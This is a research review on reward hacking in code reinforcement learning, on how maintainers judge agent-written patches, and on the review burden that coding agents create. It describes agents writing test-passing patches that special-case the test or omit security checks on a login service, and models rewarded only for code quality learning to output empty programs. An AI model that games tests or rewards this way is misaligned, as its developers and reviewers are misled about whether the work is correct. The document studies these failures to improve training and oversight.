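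Detecting that a solution is only partial requires running it on inputs the tests leave out and knowing the right answers. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) does this by comparing each patch with the project's own fix, called the reference fix. A language model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the script is run on both the patch and the reference fix. The figures here are from the November revision of the audit, which first appeared in June 2026.

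Rajan first asked models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by writing patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix in 22% of the tasks, and the stronger Sonnet 5.5 did so in 58%. Different behaviour is not always wrong, since bug reports often leave details open. In only 22% of tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patch behaved differently on an input that the bug report described. Comparing patches with the reference fix was necessary because, when the attacker could not see that fix, 31% of its supposed exploits were the same as the fix apart from trivial differences in form.

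These attacks show what the tests would accept. To find out what training had actually rewarded, Rajan examined the data behind an existing open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers had trained it to imitate 5,016 attempts that they kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix, and 169 of them (19%) gave a different result from the fix on a case that the bug report described. A language model judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model confirmed 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 to be wrong, so the share of wrong patches is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person checked the labels.

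The wrong patches include both overt hacks and partial solutions. One special-cases the test by skipping the exact item it checks. Another loads only 400 of the 589 components it should load for analysing source code. A third leaves out the security checks on a login service. In R2E-Gym, another training set, 5.4% of the patches were wrong, including one that sends a cookie to every subdomain even when a setting should prevent that. A reviewer could spot the special case by reading the change, but would need to know what the login service should check to notice that the checks are missing.

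The gap between the attacks and the training data is encouraging, because it shows that agents submit far fewer wrong patches than the tests would accept, at least when nobody asks them to cheat. Wrong fixes also seem rarer in newer collections. Rajan found them in 2.3% of the rewarded attempts sampled from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, and in 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) from the public leaderboard of the DeepSWE benchmark. The true rates could be higher, because the comparison with the reference fix uses only about ten inputs per task and will miss partial solutions that fail on rarer inputs.

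### Stronger tests as a reward

When weak tests reward partial solutions, the obvious remedy is to write better ones. Language models can write many tests, but those tests need checking. In Rajan's audit, 62% of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the reference fix.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, use faulty programs to generate tests instead. Their method, RobustTests, has a language model write faulty solutions to a competition problem and keeps those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others. The model then reads a batch of these programs and writes inputs meant to make at least one of them fail. A checking program discards inputs that violate the rules of the problem, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. Finally, the method groups tests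 that catch the same faulty programs and picks representatives from each group to avoid testing the same mistake repeatedly. The resulting suite has about 200 tests per problem, compared with about 100 in the original dataset, CodeContests+.

For the leap-year function, the method might use a program that treats every century year as an ordinary year. It would then search for an input that program gets wrong, such as 2000.

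The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems of medium difficulty. When trained with the original tests, the model scored 65.4% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. It scored 68.4% with RobustTests and 66.2% with the best competing test set. On Codeforces problems, RobustTests raised the score from 35.6% to 38.5%. These gains in correctness are modest, and the study did not examine whether the remaining wrong programs were more or less convincing to people.

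When selecting faulty programs, the method drops any program that passes all the existing tests, on the assumption that it is correct. But the most harmful partial solutions also pass all these tests, so the method drops them too. The new tests may still catch some of them, since different wrong programs often share mistakes, but the method doesn't target them directly. Comparing the passing programs with a trusted solution on many random inputs, as far as the problem allows, would bring these partial solutions into the pool.

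RobustTests also changes the reward, because some of the generated tests will still be faulty and an all-or-nothing reward would then give correct programs nothing. The intended rule, for a program that passes a share *q* of the tests, is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{if } q = 1 \\ 0.1\,q & \text{if } 0 < q < 1 \\ -0.1 & \text{if } q = 0 \end{cases}$$

Partial credit could encourage partial solutions even though a program that passes 90% of the tests earns only 0.09. The researchers trained with GRPO, which in its standard form divides the differences in reward between attempts by their spread. If seven of eight attempts earn 0.03 and the last earns 0.09, the last would be reinforced as strongly as a single correct program among seven complete failures. On problems that the model cannot solve, the rule would therefore reinforce whichever partial solution passes the most tests, whereas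 an all-or-nothing reward would reinforce nothing. Without partial credit, the model still scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench, about half a point lower, so a developer worried about partial solutions could keep the stronger tests and drop the partial credit.

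## Would maintainers accept the test-passing code of current agents?

Maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a project's codebase, would often reject agents' test-passing code, at least from agents of 2024 and 2025. In a study published in March 2026, maintainers of three open-source projects accepted roughly four in ten of the agents' test-passing patches, compared with about seven in ten human-written ones. The strongest models of late 2026 still miss many of the requirements that maintainers write down, although agent code that real projects have merged does about as well as human code on several measures. None of this research compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, only agents with people or with test scores, so it cannot show how much of the problem comes from that training.

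### What four maintainers rejected

The researchers recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. The four reviewed 296 agent-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These patches came from five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. Judging by the counts for each model, 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The researchers did not tell them where a patch came from, though they may sometimes have guessed.

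The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection does not prove that a patch is bad. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjustment narrowed the gap between the share of tasks on which the agents passed the tests and the share on which they satisfied the maintainers from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

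The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. A rough 95% interval of 55% to 81% would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points, so there is clearly a gap, though its size is uncertain.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code. Others failed at their core task despite passing the tests, because the bug was still there or the fix had bugs of its own.

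Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only fault was poor code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

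The gap remains even under a more lenient standard, so maintainers' fussiness over small details does not explain it. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When the researchers counted every agent patch above that mark as a success, the agents still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

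The comparison with human developers was uneven. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automated tests and style checks that normally run on a proposed change, although they knew the patches had passed a test-based grader. On the other hand, the researchers helped the agents by removing leftover debugging files and asking maintainers not to object to missing tests. The researchers do not claim that agents cannot write acceptable patches, and they expect better instructions to fix many of the quality problems.

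It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, adjusted acceptance rose faster than test scores.

### Newer models and written requirements

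No one appears to have repeated this blind review with models from the second half of 2026. The closest substitutes are benchmarks whose authors list the flaws that would lead a maintainer to reject a patch. Software, sometimes including a language model, then checks each patch for those flaws.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, runs one such benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. A patch that misses any essential requirement (a "blocker") scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all requirements that it meets. Besides correctness, the requirements also cover, for example, whether the patch leaves unrelated code alone and whether the agent's own tests fail on the original, broken code, as a useful test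 of a bug fix should.

One task asked for a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING`, through which the program would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for only the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly to the error stream, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The output is the same either way, so a test of the output cannot detect this. But if someone later redirects `LOG_WARNING` to a file, only the first line of the warning will go there.

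Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Grok 4.7 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. Some of the new requirements target partial solutions. For instance, the request may mention a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and the agent should fix both.

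These scores are not acceptance rates, and they can understate the share of patches that clear every blocker, because a patch that clears them earns at most full marks and any other patch earns nothing. If the patches that cleared every blocker earned 85% of the marks on average, a score of 45.5% would mean that about 54% of all patches cleared them.

The benchmark also has no reported scores for human patches. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found edge cases that the merged change had missed. Some code that maintainers accepted might therefore fail the benchmark. Cognition sells a coding agent, and its results are hard to check because it did not plan to publish the original tasks. The scores in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page about an intermediate version of the benchmark, come from Cognition's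 leaderboard.

The same two models also led on a separate benchmark, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), which tested seven models on 100 changes that practising engineers had requested in unfamiliar codebases. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%. The grader gives partial credit, but some requirements are mandatory. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader had to classify trial patches correctly, including lazy and adversarial ones. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs.

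On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the best system had reached 97% by September 2026, according to Kadam. The newer benchmarks also have much harder tasks, so the gap between their scores and that figure does not measure how much stricter maintainers are than tests. Pigott chose tasks because current models struggled with them. Kadam also tested thirteen current models and found that more capable models write more maintainable code, so the models of late 2026 would probably do better with the four maintainers than Sonnet 4.5 did.

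### Programs that agents keep extending

Patches that are each reasonable enough to accept may still add up to a codebase that is hard to change. Orlanski and colleagues studied this by having agents repeatedly extend code they had written themselves, across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each new stage, the agent received a further requirement and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation. It never saw the tests. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files and later adds other languages, pattern matching and automatic fixes. An agent that scatters rules for Python throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it or work around it.

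Erosion, the share of complexity in already complex functions, increased in 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of wasteful or duplicated lines, increased in 75.5%. The average program's count of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of its worst function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which one helper function could have replaced. A reviewer has to read all fourteen branches to be sure none differs from the rest by mistake.

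The researchers calculated the same scores for 473 human-written Python projects. The last column of the table gives the share of stages at which an agent passed every test, including the tests from earlier stages.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written projects | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |
| All agents | 0.68 | 0.44 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
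| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, with a prompt against needless code | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

The human projects did different jobs from the agents' programs, and many were large and mature, so the averages are not directly comparable. Changes over time are somewhat better evidence. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects' histories, compared with 77% of the agents' runs. Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in agent code. This ratio means little, because a step for an agent was a whole new feature, while a step for a human project was the interval between two randomly chosen commits (saved changes).

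Agents can write code without high erosion. When the prompt listed wasteful habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's code had lower erosion than the average human project, but the number of stages the model fully passed fell from 29 to 18. Most models' code still deteriorated from one stage to the next. None of the 15 models passed every stage of any problem.

### Does agent code make the next task harder?

Erosion matters to a maintainer only if it makes later work slower or less reliable. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on later work directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took tasks from four benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the functions that each task required changing. An agent rewrote the missing code from a description. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the tests for the existing behaviour and did not already solve the task.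 The same model then attempted the task twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the original human code.

Agents usually did worse when they started from agent code than from human code. They did better with human code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, better with agent code in three, and equally well in one. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% of tasks solved to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5 did slightly better with agent code on two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 6.2 points on another, but that benchmark had only 16 usable tasks, so the gain is one task. The average drop across models was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

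The researchers looked at cases where a model succeeded when starting from the human's code but failed when starting from the agent's, or the reverse. Differences in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume or length between the two versions did not predict which one led to success. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code handles bad input or errors, for example by returning an empty value where the human code raises an error. The odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change. Still, all the predictors together explained little, and a language model could trace the later failure to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined.

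Patel and colleagues describe the two starting versions as functionally equivalent, but they checked this only with tests. Some of what looks like poor maintainability may be ordinary bugs that passed the first tests and showed up in the next task. The final tests may also favour human code. They were written for a codebase with the human error handling, so a sensible solution built on different error handling could fail. Agents did all of the follow-on work, so the experiment does not show whether people find agent code harder to extend. Its newest models date from before the middle of 2026.

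### Agent changes that projects have merged

Acceptance rates in real projects provide evidence about ordinary use, but they are hard to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites studies in which projects accepted agents' changes less often than human ones, one of which compared changes the same people made with and without Claude Code. But many rejections have little to do with the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues examined 717 cases by hand in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). Only 35.7% of the rejected changes showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were rejected because of the project's workflow, and the researchers found no stated reason for the rest.

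Outcomes after a merge vary a lot by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts, commits that undo an earlier change, within 90 days. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran the code checker SonarQube on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents.

| Author of the change | Reverted within 90 days | Bug fixes that added a SonarQube issue | Median lines changed |
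|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.5% | not measured | 52 |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 13.2% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 53.3% (8 of 15) | 495 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 22.5% | 96 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 20.8% | 76 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 26.0% | 61 |

The first and last columns come from Kraishan, and the middle one from Cynthia and colleagues. Only the revert rates of Codex and Devin differ significantly from the human rate. Kraishan also found patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written into the code, in 2.9% of agent changes and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5%, perhaps because its changes were much larger.

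Codex's advantage may be partly an artefact. Kraishan drew the human changes from 810 projects in which agents had also worked, and those projects contain 9,750 agent changes. But Codex's revert rate alone is based on 17,756 changes, so many of them must come from other projects. The method also looks for revert messages on the file that a change altered most, so it could pick up reverts of other changes. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may pick the easier ones.

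About 16% of the bug fixes that Cynthia and colleagues examined added at least one issue. Most issues concerned maintainability, especially duplicated text strings and functions with excessive cognitive complexity. Only 48 were bugs, and nearly half of those were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which would normally crash when run. Adjusting for the size of the change removed most of the differences between agents. The study had no human bug fixes for comparison, so it does not show whether 16% is high.

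Reviewers may be missing some of the duplication in agents' code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents were more likely than people to write new code for something the project could already do, yet reviewers wrote fewer angry or disgusted comments about agents' changes. Reviewers may have been polite about code they didn't approve of, but someone who reads only the changed lines will also not see that the same logic exists elsewhere.

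Another measure is how long merged lines last before someone modifies them. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed about 649,000 lines in 215 projects and found that agent code lasted longer than human code. With every merged change weighted equally, agent lines were 17% less likely than human lines to be modified at any given time. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed code from the same projects in 88 ways. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of these analyses than would be expected by chance. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method, and comparisons within the same project found no difference.

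Code's survival is an ambiguous sign of its quality, because unnoticed errors survive too. The reasons for later changes are more informative. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. People and agents modified agent code about as often as human code overall, but corrective changes, such as bug and security fixes, were 46% more frequent in agent code. Agent changes also introduced more security weaknesses at merge, which conflicts with Kraishan's result from an earlier period.

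The 46% depends on correctly identifying which later changes were corrections. Xia and Miller sorted the changes mainly with rules based on keywords and message prefixes, and used a language model for unclear cases. One of them checked 100 labels by hand and found almost perfect agreement. But when Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result for corrections changed with the classification method. In their tests, keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. The higher rate of corrections is plausible, but repeating the study with better labels could shrink it considerably.

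Xia and Miller also found that agent code needed more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with a maintenance burden about 6% higher. Projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways, so the lack of review may not be the cause. Agent code also needed more maintenance in projects with weaker testing, but that result was not statistically significant.

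## How much work does agent-written code make for reviewers?

Agents clearly give reviewers more changes to check. At some companies the average change has also grown a lot, although the largest study found almost no growth. The evidence is weakest on whether a line of agent code takes more effort to check than a line of human code, or hides more errors. These three parts multiply:

$$\text{review work} = \text{number of changes} \times \text{lines per change} \times \text{effort per line}$$

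If each part grows by 30%, the work more than doubles.

Company records can measure the first two parts directly. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) compares Meta's figures with those from a year earlier. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from an analytics platform to follow firms before and after they adopted coding agents, and compares them with firms that adopted later or not at all. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The figures cited here from that paper come from a summary by Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

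Surveys can ask about all three parts, but the answers depend on memory and impressions. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. LeadDev's survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so benefits if people think review is in trouble.

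| Source | Number of changes | Size of a change | Effort or errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues (Meta) | +51% per developer | +106% lines | Not measured |
| Chen and Stratton (655 firms) | +36% | About +6%, calculated from the rise in lines | Active review 59% longer, 39% more comments per change |
| Newman and colleagues (survey) | 56% find it harder to keep up, 22% easier | 60% see oversized changes more often, 13% less often | 40% see subtly incorrect code more often, 26% less often |
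| LeadDev survey, from Kerner (vendor-sponsored) | Half report a rise of at least 25% per developer | 67% report larger changes | 58% understand the intent of AI code but not every detail |

### More changes, and sometimes larger ones

If the growth in size applies to all changes, Meta's two figures imply that each developer now submits about three times as many lines for review as a year earlier (1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1). Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to agents. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Adams and colleagues don't report how far the share fell, so it's unclear how serious the delay is.

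Public projects have had a similar influx. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's count that agents were submitting over 17 million pull requests (sets of changes for review) a month in June 2026. Some of these pull requests waste reviewers' time. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one.

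The studies disagree about how much larger pull requests have become. Chen and Stratton found that lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, or about 6% more lines per pull request. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in data from the developer-productivity firm DX. Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究* (2026) reports that a study of 100,000 developers found 741% more lines but 65% more pull requests with agents that work alongside a developer. That would make the average pull request about five times as long if all the lines went through pull requests, but many of them may not have.

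The studies probably disagree partly because they compare different things. Chen and Stratton subtract growth that also occurred at firms without agents, which a year-over-year comparison can't do. They also average over everyone at a firm that has adopted agents, including people who hardly use them, so a company where most developers use agents heavily could see much more growth than their average. Large changes were already a problem in 2016, when review size was among the top three difficulties in a Microsoft study of 911 developers that Houck mentions.

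### What each change costs the reviewer

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of respondents said they encountered subtly incorrect code in about half or more of their reviews. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Interviewees said that such changes can pass their tests, and that a reviewer may need to know the product well to notice what broke.

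Authors who don't check their own submissions make more work for reviewers. About half of respondents (49%) said that authors were more often unable to explain a change than before AI, while 26% said less often. Some interviewees had reviewed changes for authors who merely passed review comments to an agent and returned its answers. Reviewers can infer little from a colleague's good record when the colleague may not have read the code. One interviewee said that he used to read changes from reliable colleagues less rigorously, but now has to treat every change like an intern's work.

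The survey doesn't support all of the interviewees' complaints. Respondents reported no clear change in how often they found problems that the author should have caught, or code that ignored the project's conventions. More respondents reported a decrease than an increase in how often authors failed to address their comments. Descriptions that lacked necessary context had also become less common, presumably because a language model can write a decent description in seconds. Newman and colleagues had picked most of the interviewees for their heavy review loads, while the survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on a change. Careless authors may therefore be a bigger problem for the busiest reviewers than for everyone else.

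These results are also impressions from one company, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Most of the before-and-after questions went to about 240 to 320 people each. People who feel swamped may be more likely to answer a survey about review, or they may have no time for it.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. All the code came from human-written projects, but the researchers had added faults and labelled some passages as generated by a language model. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, to isolate the effect of believing that a model wrote it.

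Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 on a six-line passage with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage. It made no meaningful difference on very short passages. This is some evidence that the effects of size and effort per line aren't simply additive, because the extra caution added proportionally more time on the longer passage. But there were only seven passages, and the effect varied a lot between people.

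Many participants said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't show it. Readers who inspect code closely make short jumps from one point to the next, and the average jump was about as long with the label as without it. Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many of the added faults people found, so it's unclear whether the extra seconds improved the reviews. They cite earlier work in which longer looks at faulty code were correlated with finding more bugs, but that correlation is hard to interpret because someone who has spotted a bug tends to keep looking at it.

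The experiment does not show whether real agent code is harder to check. Testing that would require reviewers to look for bugs in agent-written and human-written solutions to the same tasks, without knowing which was which. There seems to be no such experiment with current agents, and therefore no good estimate of how many more bugs a reviewer misses per thousand lines in agent code. The nearest result is still the APPS study, which compared two versions of a model rather than a model with people. Evaluators made many more mistakes on the trained model's programs, despite spending slightly longer on them (558 against 540 seconds).

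### Is review the bottleneck?

In the November version of their paper, Chen and Stratton report that the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% after firms adopted agents. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7% and the number of comments on each by 38.6%, so reviewers wrote nearly twice as many comments in total.

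Much of the added review time may be spent waiting rather than reading. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 43.4% more labour into review, almost exactly matching the growth in lines of code. If that estimate covers all review work, the labour per line hardly changed. The extra days could then come from authors revising their code and from reviewers taking longer to return to it.

Some of their findings suggest that review may slow the extra code down rather than hold nearly all of it back. The August version, which covered 718 firms, found no significant rise in finished work (measured by resolved tasks in the firms' issue trackers) and ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The November version estimates a rise of 13.7%, which is borderline significant and above the August limit.

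The quality of the submitted code may also be a bigger constraint than the shortage of reviewers. The August version reports that a larger share of changes needed revision, and Pipeline Mag's AI-generated summary *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled. If agents submitted better drafts, the same reviewers could approve more of them. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue but wouldn't improve the drafts, and it would be slow because people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. The summary adds that firms may have made their approval rules stricter after outages, which could lengthen reviews regardless of code quality.

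A merged change still needs other human work before release. In the study of 100,000 developers, agents produced 741% more lines of code, but releases rose by only 20%. The researchers attribute this gap to the stages that still depend on people, including review, integration and distribution, so faster review alone might not increase releases much.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites a more dramatic figure from Faros AI, which sells developer analytics. Faros AI found that median review time was 441.5% higher in each organisation's period of highest AI use than in its period of lowest use. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed between those periods, so the estimate from Chen and Stratton is more credible. Faros AI also found that 31.3% more pull requests went through without any review, which is easy to miss when looking only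 at average review time.

### From reading to a few quick tests

A reviewer who receives more code but has no more time can't read all of it. Suppose a reviewer spends eight hours a week on reviews, within the 6 to 10 hours that the median respondent reported to Newman and colleagues. If 16 changes of 100 lines each arrive that week, the reviewer has 30 minutes per change, or 18 seconds per line. If the changes grow in number and size as they did at Meta, the reviewer receives 24 changes of 206 lines each and has 20 minutes per change, or about 6 seconds per line.

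Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful reading takes 15 seconds per line and trying three simple inputs takes six minutes. Reading a change used to take 25 minutes, which fitted into the available half hour. It now takes more than 50 minutes, while the three tests still take about six, because the time needed to run code on a simple input hardly depends on the code's length. If the code is also harder to follow, reading takes even longer, but the testing time doesn't increase.

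This would push reviewers to rely on simple tests, as the simple-test reward assumed they do. The more agent code there was, the more they would rely on those tests, which are what a model trained on such a reward is best at passing. The number of missed bugs would also grow faster than the amount of code, since reviewers would miss a larger share of the bugs.

This chain of reasoning is an inference, because none of these studies varied reviewers' workload and recorded whether they switched from reading to testing. Some evidence supports the separate steps. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% of respondents felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI, while 13% felt it less often. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted became more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".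 Using AI for review was not associated with less trouble keeping up.

In the LeadDev survey, only 11% of respondents said that they mostly check that AI code runs and passes its tests, even though the survey's sponsor might have preferred a higher figure. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bertram and co-workers, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they were told that a patch came from a machine. This shows that reviewers can start to rely on tests without any increase in workload, but looking at the tests that come with a patch is different from making up two or three of one's own. Khojah and colleagues gave their participants no tests, so they could not have seen this shift.

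No human reviewer took part in 44.3% of the 230 merged pull requests by agents that Amplifying's *Coding Agents* counted in May and June 2026. The projects all belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars on GitHub. The person who gave the agent its task may have read the code before merging it, but GitHub would not record that as a review.

The best evidence against the inference comes from the 655 firms. Reviews there became longer and produced more comments, which would be unlikely if most reviewers had switched to a few quick tests. The number of bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. Woodruff had argued that most teams end up approving changes as a formality, but he withdrew the claim days later, after reading the study. He also points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide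 to outages. Bug reports are especially likely to miss partial solutions, because a bug that appears only on unusual inputs can go unreported for months.

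## Can a model be trained or steered to write code that is easier to check?

Developers can get a model to write code that analysis tools and model judges score higher and that human raters prefer, but nobody appears to have shown that reviewers then catch more of its bugs. The closest result is in grade-school mathematics, where one training method helped people under time pressure tell right solutions from wrong ones. For code, most methods improve the score they optimise far more than any other measure of quality.

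### Rewards from static analysis

A static analyser is a convenient source of reward because it is fast and needs no human. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several analysers that look for problems such as overly complex functions, unused variables, poor names and passwords written into the code. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to *W*, the quality score is 1/(1 + *W*), and the whole reward is

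$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{tests}} + 0.5\,\frac{1}{1+W}$$

The format term checks that the answer contains one complete block of code, and the test term is the share of tests passed.

The researchers trained three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without the quality term. They had a language model write these problems because the problems in APPS and similar benchmarks were too simple to show much difference in code quality.

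| Model | Quality score without → with the quality term | Tests passed without → with the quality term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.77 → 0.88 | 57% → 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 → 0.89 | 60% → 61% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 → 0.86 | 31% → 22% |

Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness holds for only two of the three models. They also showed people pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen, in random order and without saying which was which. The raters preferred the version trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned to please the analysers. But the raters chose the snippet "of higher quality" and did not look for bugs. In one published pair, the preferred program has type hints and no unused import, differences that a reader notices at a glance.

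The weights also make it possible to game the reward. Taken literally, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 to a program that does nothing and triggers no findings. A program that passes every test but has one finding of medium severity, with a weight of 2.5, earns only about 0.64. The three models did not start writing empty programs, although OLMo's loss of correctness may be a mild case of the same trade of correctness for fewer findings.

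*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) reports that a model rewarded only for quality, and not for passing tests, learned to write empty code or bare comments, which trigger no warnings from an analyser. Kadam's review recounts this result and also mentions a study in which practically empty output got a perfect maintainability index. The usual remedy is to reward passing tests and quality together, as *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* goes on to do. That rules out empty programs, but a program that special-cases its tests can still pass them without triggering warnings.

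When the two are combined and all of a model's attempts at a hard problem pass equally few tests, only the quality term distinguishes them, so GRPO reinforces the tidiest wrong program. This could help reviewers, because short functions with clear names tend to expose bugs, or hurt them, because type hints and documentation may mostly make the code look trustworthy.

A later paper, *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026), traces each warning back to the tokens that caused it, so that training penalises the offending line instead of the whole program. The share of problems its 1.5-billion-parameter model solved on a standard Python benchmark rose from 46% to 65%. The paper reports no measure of readability, so it is unclear whether the style part of the reward affected it.

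### Rewards from a model judge

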